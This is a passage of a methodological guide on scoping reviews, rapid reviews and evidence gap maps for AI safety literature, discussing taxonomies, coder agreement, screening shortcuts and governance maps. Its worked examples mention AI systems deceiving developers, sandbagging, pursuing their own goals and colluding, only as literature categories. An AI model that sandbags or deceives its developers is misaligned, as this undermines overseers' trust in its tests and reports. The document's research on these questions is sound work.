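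The starting framework is still visible in the result, since six of the seven domains closely follow Weidinger's six. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens" and may separate the synthesis from the ideas in the original papers. Starting from several frameworks can reduce this problem. Carroll and colleagues merged all five of their models because none contained every theme, and *Assessing the acceptability of technological health innovations in sub-Saharan Africa* also combined several frameworks. A team working on a disputed AI topic could merge one framework from each rival vocabulary.

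Slattery and colleagues also report two weaknesses in how they applied the categories. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant, and the team says that coding everything twice would reduce bias and error. They also haven't tested whether people outside the team can use the taxonomies reliably. Reliability matters here because many risks fit more than one domain, and coders had to choose the most relevant one. For example, disinformation produced with AI could go under misinformation or malicious use, and two sensible people might choose differently.

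### How the grain of the categories changes a ranking

Hagendorff ranked his 19 topics by how often the literature mentions them, and fairness came first by a wide margin. His fairness topic includes biased outputs, unequal access to AI, concentration of power in large laboratories and the diversity of the AI workforce. Slattery and colleagues put concentration of power under socioeconomic harm instead. Hagendorff also counted safety and alignment as separate topics, although he says they overlap.

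Decisions like these can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two reviewers have the same 84 mentions and five detailed codes, but group them differently.

| Detailed code | Mentions | Reviewer A's topic | Reviewer B's topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased outputs | 24 | Fairness | Fairness |
| Unequal access to AI | 12 | Fairness | Economic power |
| Power of large laboratories | 10 | Fairness | Economic power |
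| Catastrophic misuse | 18 | Safety | Safety |
| AI with the wrong goals | 20 | Alignment | Safety |

Reviewer A's most frequently mentioned categories are fairness (46 mentions), alignment (20) and safety (18). Reviewer B's are safety (38), fairness (24) and economic power (22). Neither reviewer has made a mistake, but a funder who saw only one ranking could misjudge what researchers care about.

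The unit of counting can also change the ranking. Hagendorff counted mentions, and one article can contribute several. Suppose 15 of the 24 mentions of biased outputs came from a single long survey, while all 20 mentions of AI with the wrong goals came from different documents. Counting documents instead would then put AI with the wrong goals first of the two, with 20 documents against at most ten for biased outputs.

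Fairness led Hagendorff's ranking so clearly that it might stay first under other groupings, but the order further down is less certain. He published the full list of issues, so readers can see how he grouped them. A team publishing a ranking should also give the count for every detailed code, count documents as well as mentions, and try at least one other reasonable grouping. If the order changes, the team should report the counts without the ranking.

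### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people who code the same entries will agree on some of them by luck. If a category is rare, they can agree most of the time just by answering "no". Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 23 entries describes an AI system deceiving its developers. Each coder says yes to two entries, and only one entry gets a yes from both.

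| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Coder A: yes** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Coder A: no** | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| **Total** | 2 | 21 | 23 |

They agree on 21 of the 23 entries, or 91.3%. Each says yes to 2 entries and no to 21. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes in (2/23)², or 0.8%, of cases and both say no in (21/23)², or 83.4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 84.1%, and kappa is (0.913 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841), or about 0.45.

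The same 91% agreement can occur with very different values of kappa. If the coders had each said yes to 11 of 23 entries, and ten of those were the same, kappa would be 0.83. If each had said yes to only one entry, and a different one, kappa would be slightly below zero. Readers therefore can't calculate kappa from the fact that the Repository's screeners agreed on 21 of 23 records, and that figure covers only screening, not the coding of risks.

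A common convention calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but with only 23 entries, a single answer can move kappa out of that range. If coder B changed the one yes that coder A didn't share to a no, kappa would rise from 0.45 to 0.65. For a rare category, the team should therefore publish the whole two-by-two table, so that readers can see that the coders gave four yes answers in total and that only two of those matched.

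*The Rise of Scoping Reviews in Nursing Science* recommends charting in duplicate and reporting how well the coders agreed. A large project can at least double-code a sample. A random tenth of the Repository's 1,725 risks is about 170, which a second coder could code in roughly six hours at two minutes each. Ideally, the second coder should come from outside the team. People who built the categories together may agree because they remember their discussions, so a high kappa between them wouldn't show that the definitions are clear.

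### Does a taxonomy fix the categories too early?

A taxonomy of a young field may settle its categories before anyone knows which ones matter. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review the design of AI systems. A risk that isn't on the list could then get less attention. Also, if new frameworks reuse the categories and the Repository later includes those frameworks, the new entries will fit the taxonomy without being independent evidence that its categories are right.

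A taxonomy with numbered versions can still change. Slattery and colleagues review proposed documents twice a year, log each update on their website, and have promised to say so if the Repository becomes a static archive. The field would have categories even without the Repository, since they had already found dozens of competing frameworks, few of which had a stated process for revision.

The growth of the database gives some support to both sides. The three logged rounds of revision covered 777 risks, less than half of the present 1,725, but only one subdomain has been added since then, for risks from interacting AI systems. This could mean that the categories were sound, or that coders had become used to fitting every risk into an existing category. A test with outside coders, who could mark risks as fitting nowhere, would help show which explanation is right.

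On balance, the reply is stronger, provided that the team keeps the authors' wording and recodes old entries whenever it changes a category. Otherwise a revision can create a false trend. If a subdomain contained 60 risks and the team moved 25 of them to a new subdomain, anyone comparing the two versions would see a fall of 42%, even though no author had changed their mind.

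## Shortening the work: rapid reviews

At one minute per record, one person would need about 130 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to screen the 7,945 titles and abstracts behind the AI Risk Repository. Reading the full texts would take more time. A team with one month for the whole review has to decide which steps it can do without.

Research offers only limited guidance on which shortcuts to take in a rapid review. *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence*, an early attempt to compare rapid methods, found five systematic reviews and one randomised trial, but none of the reviews was good enough to support firm conclusions. *Paper 2*, a later guide, reports that data are still scarce. Policymakers will accept some loss of certainty to get a review sooner, but they expect it to be nearly as valid as a systematic one.

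### What each shortcut costs

The middle column follows the 2024 Cochrane guidance by Garritty and colleagues.

| Shortcut | Cochrane's advice | What is known about the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower question | Limit interventions, comparators and settings, and rate at most seven outcomes, without making the review useless for the decision | No figure; the team leaves documents out on purpose |
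| Fewer databases | Search at least two | The evidence concerns medical databases, so it may not apply to AI |
| Date limit | Consider one if the topic gives a reason for it | Depends on the topic |
| English only | Apply the limit when selecting documents, not when searching | Little effect on the conclusions of reviews of clinical treatments |
| One screener | Have two people screen about 20% of records, then continue with one if they agree | In one trial, one person missed 13% of relevant studies and two people missed 3% |
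| No citation chasing | Limit extra searches, for example to reference lists | About 30% of the included documents in two AI reviews |
| No critical appraisal | Keep it, but focus on the main outcomes and have one person judge and another check | No figure; the review can't say how far to trust the findings |
| Existing reviews instead of original studies | Take data from systematic reviews where they exist | The review inherits their omissions and their age |

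Narrowing the question is the safest of these shortcuts, because readers can see from the title what the team left out. Date limits are harder to judge. A review of tests on current language models loses little by starting in 2023, but in a review of loss of control, the same limit would exclude Scherer's 2016 paper, which distinguishes between local and general control.

Cochrane advises against an English-only limit where important studies are likely to appear in other languages, and gives complementary medicine as an example. By the same reasoning, a review of AI regulation around the world should include Chinese documents.

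Citation chasing found five of the 16 articles in McLean's review and 13 of the 43 documents in the AI Risk Repository. Two reviews can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that a team working on AI safety should drop a third or fourth database before it drops citation chasing.

Skipping some steps saves almost no time. For example, a librarian can usually peer-review a search string in an hour or two, and Garritty and colleagues cite evidence that searches without peer review often miss many studies.

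### One screener or two

Screening with one person takes about 60% less time than screening with two, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. The saving is more than half, probably because a single screener has no disagreements to settle.

The same review describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), who had a crowd of volunteers screen abstracts. One person missed 13.4% of the relevant studies on average (95% confidence interval 9% to 19%), and two people missed 2.5% (1% to 5%). If the two people's mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 1.8% (0.134²). The higher observed figure may mean that some studies are hard for everyone to recognise, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

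*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (2019) combined four evaluations covering 23 single screenings of titles and abstracts. Single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median may be lower than in the trial because this review excluded evaluations in which the screeners were students or had no experience. For a team planning its work, the range matters more than the median because the team can't know in advance how many studies its own screener will miss.

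Missing studies doesn't always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* describes two earlier studies of single screening, which changed no conclusions in one study but changed them substantially in three of six screenings in the other.

A team can also use a second screener only for the records that most need one. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports that one person could reject records that failed several criteria, or a more objective one, and the review would still find 98% to 100% of the relevant records. In a review of sandbagging, one person could reject a paper about golf, but two people should judge a paper in which a model underperforms for unclear reasons.

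Cochrane's 20% test is weak when relevant records are rare. Suppose two people screen 200 of 1,000 records, and the first finds all four relevant ones while the second finds three. They agree on 199 of the 200 records, and their kappa is 0.85, above the 0.8 that Cochrane suggests as good agreement. If the second person then continues alone, the review depends on someone who has just missed a quarter of the relevant records. Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit (2026), in *Rapid Reviews*, now tell teams to interpret kappa in light of how common relevant studies are. A team can do this by counting how many of the relevant records each person found.

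### Why clinical trials may be an easy case

Most of these figures come from health reviews, many of which look for clinical trials. Reports of randomised trials usually contain the word "randomised", and medical databases label them with standard terms, so a screener can often decide from a few words. An abstract about sandbagging, however, may not contain the word "sandbagging".

Health reviewers also miss more studies when relevance is harder to recognise. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers wrongly rejected four of 109 relevant studies (4%). None of the four titles names its review's topic. For example, one study in a review of quarantine was called *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers missed 14 of 123 studies (11%). The review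 team attributes this partly to the difficulty of identifying trials with non-clinical participants and partly to training with only five practice records. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A second screener helps less when both screeners know the same terms. If neither has seen "gradual disempowerment" used for loss of control, both may reject a relevant paper that uses the phrase, and the error won't show up in their agreement score.

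The losses can also do more damage to a scoping review. Suppose 60 documents are relevant and 15 of them (25%) use the term "disempowerment". A screener who misses eight documents at random will probably miss about two of those 15, leaving 13 of 52, still 25%. If all eight missing documents use the term, only seven of 52 remain (13%), and the review misdescribes the field by understating how common the term is.

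A rapid review can sometimes miss documents with little harm. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, used one to choose methods for finding security threats in software that contains generative AI. They searched only Scopus, screened 337 records, included eight studies and picked three methods to try at a small company. They needed a few good candidates rather than a complete list, so missing a paper could at worst mean missing a better method.

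### The MIT evidence scan of mitigations

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) took a much bigger shortcut in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* by doing no systematic search. They wanted to organise proposed measures against AI risks, such as audits, staged releases and whistleblower protection. They started with documents they already had, followed the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. According to an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), they also monitored social media.

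After informal screening, they chose 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that they considered foundational and widely discussed. These include a generative AI profile from the US standards institute NIST, a UK government paper on safety processes, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a California bill.

The team extracted 831 mitigations by hand because language models had proved unreliable. It defined a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. It drafted categories from four documents and revised them over three iterations, ending with four categories and 23 subcategories. These cover 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%). The 16 left over include "scalable AI infrastructure", "avoiding hype" and "safety-first culture".

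Here are seven of the subcategories:

| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents, out of 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 |

Saeri and colleagues found that people use "risk management" and "red teaming" for different actions, taken by different actors, that reduce risk in different ways. The entries under risk management range from checking whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate to updating the checks a buyer makes before purchasing generative AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that an organisation could therefore do almost anything about risk and claim to be practising risk management.

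There is less evidence on "red teaming". The paper discusses definitions of risk management at length, but it mostly treats red teaming as one example of testing and auditing. It cites another team's study for the claim that people disagree about what red teaming involves and who should do it.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did no systematic search or extensive expert consultation, and that they left out documents in other languages and mitigations for specific sectors. They also say that their categories may reproduce the confusion in the literature, and that they recorded proposed mitigations without evaluating their effectiveness, cost or interactions. They suggest a systematic review to address these limits. Their conclusion nevertheless calls the project a "rapid systematic evidence scan", which a hurried reader could easily misunderstand.

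A sample of 13 documents is enough to support claims that something exists. It shows that people have proposed mitigations of all 23 kinds and that influential documents define risk management differently. Adding another hundred documents wouldn't change either fact. The list of 23 kinds can also serve as search terms or as a first draft of a map's rows.

The review's counts don't support claims about how common a mitigation is. NIST and the UK government supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations (45%), so the totals largely reflect how finely two public bodies divided their advice. Data governance has nearly six times as many entries as whistleblower protection, but both appear in seven documents. Some of the 831 entries probably also repeat the same idea, since several documents can propose the same measure and the paper doesn't describe merging duplicates.

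Claims that a topic is neglected are the least reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative draws special attention to how rarely the documents mention model alignment (methods for making AI systems follow human values and intentions). But the team looked for frameworks that list measures for organisations, while alignment researchers mostly publish technical papers. In the December version, Saeri and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether the rare categories are neglected or just seldom mentioned, which they say needs further work. Even a random sample of 13 documents would have about a 5% chance of missing a measure that a fifth of all such documents propose (0.8¹³).

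The 98% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team revised the categories to fit these documents. A fairer test would be to classify the mitigations in ten documents the team had never seen.

### A review of reviews on AI governance

Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) call *Toward Effective AI Governance* a rapid tertiary review because it draws on existing reviews (secondary literature) rather than original studies (primary literature). In April and May 2025, they searched two digital libraries, IEEE Xplore and ACM, for peer-reviewed reviews in English from 2020 to 2024. The title or abstract had to contain "AI governance" or "AI compliance" and a term such as "systematic review". They found 55 articles and included nine. One author did all the screening and extraction.

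Readers can repeat this search, unlike the MIT scan's choice of documents, but it isn't necessarily more representative. The search string omits "responsible AI", even though that is the review's subject, as well as "AI regulation" and "AI ethics". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that authors use "governance" inconsistently and that the review's findings reflect the view of the technical computing community. A policymaker would probably learn more from the MIT scan, which includes standards and proposed legislation.

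Using a single screener saved too little time to be worthwhile here. A second person could have screened the 55 titles and abstracts in an hour, and Cochrane suggests using two screeners throughout when a search finds only a few hundred records.

Some of the findings are hard to check. The abstract names transparency and accountability as the most common principles, but the results section names transparency and privacy. The abstract also lists the EU AI Act among the most cited frameworks, but the section on frameworks gives no counts and doesn't mention the Act. The answer about good organisational practices cites only three of the nine reviews, two of which share authors.

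Reviewing existing reviews saves much work because someone else has already searched for, selected and summarised the original documents. Nine reviews might cover several hundred documents, but a review of those nine will omit any document they all missed. Three reviews that each find 60% of the relevant documents independently would together find about 94% (1 − 0.4³), but they may together find only 60% if they all use the same search terms and databases.

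Reviews can also repeat one another, so a tertiary review that included both McLean's and Uuk's would count some evidence twice.

The evidence also ages at every stage. One of Ribeiro's nine reviews, a catalogue of practices for responsible AI, first appeared as a preprint in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, although a later version followed. Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit advise judging how current a review is by the date of its last search, not its publication date. A team should do this for every review it uses and report the oldest and newest search dates.

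In AI safety, existing reviews are more useful as lists of documents than as sources of findings. A new team could combine the lists from McLean and Uuk, for example, and have 100 documents in an afternoon. It should then read the original documents for any definition or result that matters to its answer.

### A four-week plan

The plan below is for a rapid scoping review by two people, with 1,200 records and about 50 included documents. Someone working alone should narrow the question until the search returns about 600 records, and find a colleague who can help for a day.

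| Week | Two people | One person with a helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read ten documents, narrow the question with whoever asked for the review, test the search string, pilot the criteria on 20 papers, register the protocol | The helper judges the same 20 papers |
| 2 | Ask experts for documents; search two databases, one preprint server, one forum and a fixed list of laboratory sites; one person screens everything and the other judges rejections that depend on the definition | The helper judges up to 100 of those rejections |
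| 3 | Read full texts, chase citations from ten documents, chart only the facts that answer the question; the second person checks categories and key quotations | The helper checks ten documents |
| 4 | Count, look for missing vocabularies, write, and have someone from another field read the draft | The same |

Reviewers have done something similar to this week-long preparation, even under pressure. *Lessons learnt*, an account of two rapid reviews on travel and school measures during the covid-19 pandemic, lists a preliminary scoping review as an addition to Cochrane's steps.

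The team should first narrow the question and chart fewer facts, since neither hides anything from readers. Next, it can let one person reject records that are clearly off topic. Screening 1,200 records then takes 20 hours instead of 40, plus another two and a half if a second person has to check 150 rejections that depend on the definition. If the team still needs to save time, it can add a date limit that follows from the question, such as the release date of the first models of the kind it is studying.

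A rapid review can also limit citation chasing, for example to ten documents, rather than drop it. At the Repository's rate of about 200 records per document, ten documents lead to about 2,000 records, and one person can skim that many titles in under six hours. Together, the ten documents should cover every vocabulary the team knows of.

Even in a rapid review, the team shouldn't search for only one of several rival terms or skip piloting the criteria. It also shouldn't pick documents by judgement and then report percentages as if they described the field. To claim that a safeguard works, the team has to appraise the studies, even if that means covering one safeguard instead of five.

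The team should also decide in advance what to cut if the work grows. Stevens and colleagues give the example of a review of protective equipment against Ebola-like viruses. Its protocol allowed the reviewers to include other infectious diseases if they found too little evidence, and to drop less important outcomes if they found too much. An AI safety team could write in its protocol that it will exclude documents from before 2023 if the search returns more than 1,500 records, so that it makes the choice before it knows which documents will be excluded.

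Stevens and colleagues ask review authors to name each step they changed or omitted instead of describing rapid reviews in general. They also ask them to report which intended users were involved, at what stage, and whether anyone peer-reviewed the report. If the client wants only a few pages, the details can go in a linked document in a permanent public repository.

*ChatGPT and U(X)* (Seaborn, 2025), a rapid review of how researchers measure people's experience of ChatGPT, shows that even a lone reviewer can report a rapid review's shortcuts clearly. The methods section states that one person did all the screening and extraction, searched only Web of Science, and excluded preprints and reports in languages other than English and Japanese. It also gives the search string and links to a protocol registered before the search. A reader who thinks preprints matter can see that the 58 included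 reports contain none.

With invented numbers, a statement for the sandbagging review might read:

*This is a rapid scoping review. We searched two databases, one preprint server, one forum and six laboratory sites on 9 November 2026, for documents in English since 2023. One person screened all 1,200 records. A second person judged the 150 that the first had rejected because of our definition, and restored nine. We chased citations from ten of the 52 included documents and found seven of the 52 that way, so chasing the rest would probably have found more. We did not appraise the studies and draw no conclusions about which detection methods work.*

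## Building an evidence gap map

White and colleagues say that choosing the rows and columns is the most important part of making an evidence gap map, and often the hardest. Social policy teams can usually borrow categories that practitioners already use, but an AI safety team may find no agreed categories for the columns.

### How 3ie and Campbell build a map

*3ie evidence gap maps*, by Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, explains that 3ie and the Campbell Collaboration both include ongoing studies so that a funder can see what others are already paying for. The steps below follow the Campbell guidance.

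1. The team drafts the rows and columns. If a widely accepted international classification exists, it starts there. A map on disability, for instance, took both its interventions and its outcomes from a World Health Organization matrix. Otherwise, the team borrows from the strategy papers of the main organisations or from an earlier review.
2. Users correct the draft. In one exercise, the team brings about 40 cards, each naming one intervention or outcome. Participants add their own cards, sort them all into piles and name each pile. The piles become the categories.
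3. The team defines every label in a dictionary, ideally with an example study. The categories should cover the whole topic without overlapping, so that each intervention belongs in only one row.
4. Coders try the grid on 20 to 30 studies. If something doesn't fit, they widen an existing category where they can, instead of adding a new one.
5. The team searches and screens. Because maps are broad, this can mean 15,000 to 30,000 records, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical systematic review. The team also opens every review it finds and adds the eligible studies inside.
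6. Coders assign each study to every cell it addresses and record details such as its design, country and population. They don't normally record whether the intervention worked.
7. The team rates how much confidence each study's findings deserve. Campbell recommends this step but doesn't require it.
8. The team publishes the grid online with a descriptive report. Readers can click on a cell to see its studies, or filter the map to show only randomised trials, for example.

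According to 3ie's *How to use evidence gap maps* (2024), maps let users explore the findings and quality of the evidence. The grid doesn't contain the findings, so White and colleagues recommend keeping a short record of each study's main findings behind the map.

The guidance recommends four to six categories on each axis, each with a handful of subcategories, or 12 to 15 categories with no subcategories, so that the map shows a few big gaps rather than many small ones. Users often ask for more categories because they want a row named after their own programme. But a map with 25 rows and 25 columns has 625 cells, so 500 studies coded to one cell each would leave at least 125 cells empty, however well researchers had covered the topic.

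In a map that includes only reviews, an empty cell means that nobody has reviewed the topic, though studies of it may exist. A filled cell can also be misleading, because a review that looked for studies from poorer countries and found none would still appear in a map of evidence from those countries if coders classified it by its intended scope. White and colleagues say that users are "surprised, disappointed or annoyed" by such reviews, and suggest coding each review by the studies it includes.

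### A completed map on homelessness

Campbell's map of ways to help people who are homeless or at risk of homelessness is an example of a finished map. The team took its first grid from an earlier systematic review and changed it substantially after experts and users commented. One category of intervention is health and social care, with separate rows for health services, addiction support and end-of-life care. The columns include health, housing stability and public attitudes. Bubbles in each cell represent the studies, and a larger bubble means more of them. A bubble's colour shows whether the studies are primary studies or systematic reviews and how much confidence their findings deserve.

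The studies shown as bubbles on the map measure what happened to people who received help. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 198 people in two cities to one of two treatments and followed them for three years. Another study compared two kinds of primary care for homeless veterans at two medical centres over 12 months. Around 20 of the primary studies in the map come from a single Canadian project, which tested the Housing First approach in five cities. A funder who counted papers might think 20 separate projects had tested it. White and colleagues recommend, but don't require, marking papers that belong to the same study.

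Other maps are larger or broader. One for Uganda contains over 500 evaluations of development programmes. People had hardly used many of these evaluations because they didn't know about them. 3ie (2018) published a map of 73 maps, with sectors of development work as interventions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as outcomes.

Homelessness suits an evidence gap map because researchers can measure different programmes by the same outcome, the number of nights people spend in stable housing.

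### A proposal for AI safety

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people working on AI safety use evidence gap maps to set research priorities and inform policy. It included an example map with made-up ratings. The 13 rows are policies that could speed up or slow down AI progress, such as taxes, subsidies, research funding, sanctions and treaties. The three columns are data, algorithms and computing power.

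The post correctly describes a gap map as an overview of existing evidence, but its mock-up does not fit that description. Each of the 39 cells contains a rating of low, moderate or high, which the post explains using GRADE, a system for rating how certain reviewers are about an estimated effect. A "moderate" rating in GRADE means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. Reviewers would therefore need an estimate before they could rate a cell, and filling in the table would take up to 39 syntheses, which a gap map is meant to avoid.

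A table of such ratings also can't show a gap. All 39 cells are filled, and "low" could mean one small study or 20 bad ones. A cell with no studies would have no estimate to rate. The post warns readers not to confuse certainty about an effect with its size, but then confuses certainty with the existence of studies. A Campbell map can also show confidence, but by colouring the studies in a cell, so readers still see how many there are.

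The columns cause a separate problem because data, algorithms and compute are inputs to AI progress, and a policy that reduces one of them doesn't necessarily make AI safer. For example, developers with less compute might save money by doing less testing.

One reader, who knew gap maps from other fields, replied that they could be useful if the basic ideas in an area were settled enough for people to agree on outcomes. The reader wasn't sure what those outcomes would be in AI safety, but still saw value in a map that recorded only whether anyone had tried something. That is a sensible place to start, because a team can find out whether anyone has tested a safeguard even if the field hasn't agreed on how to measure success.

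### The nearest thing to a real map

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an evidence gap map that sorts actual studies of AI safety by intervention and outcome. *Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closest. It classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by subfield and type of evidence, as part of a study of how AI research deals with harm to Black communities.

Three subfields account for 72% of the papers: interpretability (761 papers on how models work inside), red teaming (422) and alignment training (398). The papers are even more concentrated by type of evidence. Almost 94% rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of the AI ethics papers in the same study. About 1% study people, 0.8% use data from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system.

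These figures are the row and column totals of a map, so they limit what its cells can contain. The audit column would hold only about nine papers (0.4% of 2,182), so if each paper belonged to one subfield, a map with ten subfields would have at least one empty cell in that column. But the totals partly reflect where the papers were published. About 97% appeared at machine learning and language processing venues, where automated metrics are normal. A search of laboratory reports might find more tests of deployed systems.

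A team could use the mitigations in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 count of AI safety papers as the map's rows. The count includes 97 papers on training systems to avoid risky actions, 66 on tracing the circuits inside a model, five on limiting a model's use of outside tools and two on locking abilities behind a password. These rows are too narrow for a map of the whole field, and the list has no outcomes for the columns.

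The 23 subcategories of mitigation in the MIT evidence scan are closer to the size Campbell recommends, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap. For example, third-party access lets outsiders test a model, so a study of external testers could go under that subcategory or under testing and auditing. A team would have to write a rule for such cases.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) could serve as an international classification, with headings such as system evaluations and verification. But it sorts research problems, not all of which are interventions. For example, "loss-of-control risk assessment" helps researchers understand a danger but doesn't by itself reduce it.

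The columns are harder to choose. Candidates include the share of attacks that succeed in tests, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and harm after release. If nearly all studies use automated metrics, the first two columns will be crowded and the third almost empty. A team that wants a standard map should therefore choose a narrow topic on which most researchers measure the same few things, such as safeguards against attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

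### Maps for topics without agreed outcomes

A team can also replace the outcomes with something that authors report more consistently.

| Rows | Columns | What a filled cell means | Example of a cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Mitigations | Someone has proposed or tested this measure against this risk | Fraud, identity checks |
| Claims | Types of evidence | Someone has supported or challenged this claim with this kind of evidence | "Models can sandbag when told to", laboratory experiment |
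| Threat models | Evaluation methods | Someone has looked for this danger in this way | Collusion between AI agents, simulation |

Saeri and colleagues call linking mitigations to risks a critical next step, because many of the mitigations they collected are listed without the risk they address. Seven of their 13 documents make the link explicit and contain 539 of the 831 mitigations, so a team could start with those. A grid of all 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository against all 23 kinds of mitigation would have 552 cells. A first version could use the seven broad risk domains and four broad mitigation categories, which would give 28 cells.

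The team building an evidence gap map needs to mark each entry as a proposal or a test. Otherwise, a cell with 30 proposals and no tests would look like the best-studied in the map.

A map of claims against evidence suits topics where authors disagree about what is true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does something similar for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sorts studies by the kinds of claim, argument and evidence they contain. It also separates studies that explicitly fit a category from those whose fit the reviewers inferred, and acknowledges that inference can blur the line between what a study contains and what its reviewers see in it. A map could mark explicit fits with solid dots and inferred fits with hollow ones.

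For sandbagging, the rows might be three claims: that models can underperform when told to, that they do so without being told, and that testers can detect it. The columns might be argument, experiments on models trained to sandbag, tests of released models, and incidents in use. Ten experiments on the first claim would be little evidence for the second, and readers could easily see that from the map. A map of interventions would have no row for either claim. Of the three alternatives, mapping claims is probably the best for a young topic, because the team doesn't have to decide which outcomes matter before it starts.

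A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and how. A map with threat models as rows and evaluation methods as columns shows which dangers people have looked for, and by which methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents might collude or fail together, but that there is little empirical evidence on this. It adds that some problems, such as an agent relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use. The columns should therefore separate tests before release from monitoring afterwards.

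Another option is to arrange safeguards by the stage at which developers apply them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, does this for measures and software tools used after a model's initial training. It leaves out most alignment methods, on the grounds that they aren't specific to safety. It also mentions research showing that many tools in an OECD catalogue use faulty or discredited metrics. A column of the map may therefore list many tools but few that work.

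### The MIT and CSET governance map

AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify over 950 of these documents in October 2025. The update announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers over 1,000.

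The map has six main axes: the AI Risk Repository's 24 risk subdomains, industry sectors, actors such as developers and users, stages of an AI system's life, legislative status, and the technical scope of each document. Readers can combine these axes on the project's website, for instance to see which risks appear in enacted laws that mention a computing power threshold.

CSET reported that the best-covered risks in the first edition were governance failure, attacks on AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort. The sectors that received the most attention were public administration, scientific research and national security, while accommodation and food, the arts, and real estate received the least. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that documents mention risks most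 often in connection with deploying and operating AI systems.

Governance failure probably should not have ranked first. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model interpreted this category too poorly for the category's rank to be reliable. Almost every document in the archive describes some form of governance, but a document should count toward this category only if it discusses how governance could fail.

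*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks closely at 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. It distinguishes documents that mention a risk at all from those with "good coverage", meaning clear measures or procedures, usually described in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
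| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competition between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interacting AI systems | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of risks depends on whether it is based on how many documents mention each risk or on what share of those documents cover it well. Nearly half the documents mention attacks on AI systems, but only 22% of those cover the subject well. Few documents mention toxic content, but 45% of them cover it well, the highest share for any risk.

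The table shows what officials and legislators wrote about, not whether their rules work. Testing that would require comparing what happened with and without a rule. A bill on AI fraud fills a cell as soon as someone proposes it, before it could have any effect. The 684 documents include proposals that may never become law, and a section on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting act counts as much as a major executive order.

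A poorly covered cell doesn't prove that the rules are weak either. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with ratings from 272 experts, who considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 20% of the federal documents that cover fraud and manipulation mention finance. That may be a real gap, but AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being written for it, and many of those laws apply to financial companies.

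Hung and colleagues turn this comparison into a score by scaling the experts' rating from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents that mention the sector. For finance and fraud, a top rating gives 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. That score would fall to zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would expect or want. Hung and colleagues rightly tell readers to use the scores to rank sectors, not to measure the size of a gap.

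Their appendix also shows why a map's dictionary needs a final check. It swaps two definitions, putting the one for cyberattacks and weapons under fraud and the one for fraud under cyberattacks. This may be only a printing error, but readers can't tell from the appendix which definitions the classification used.

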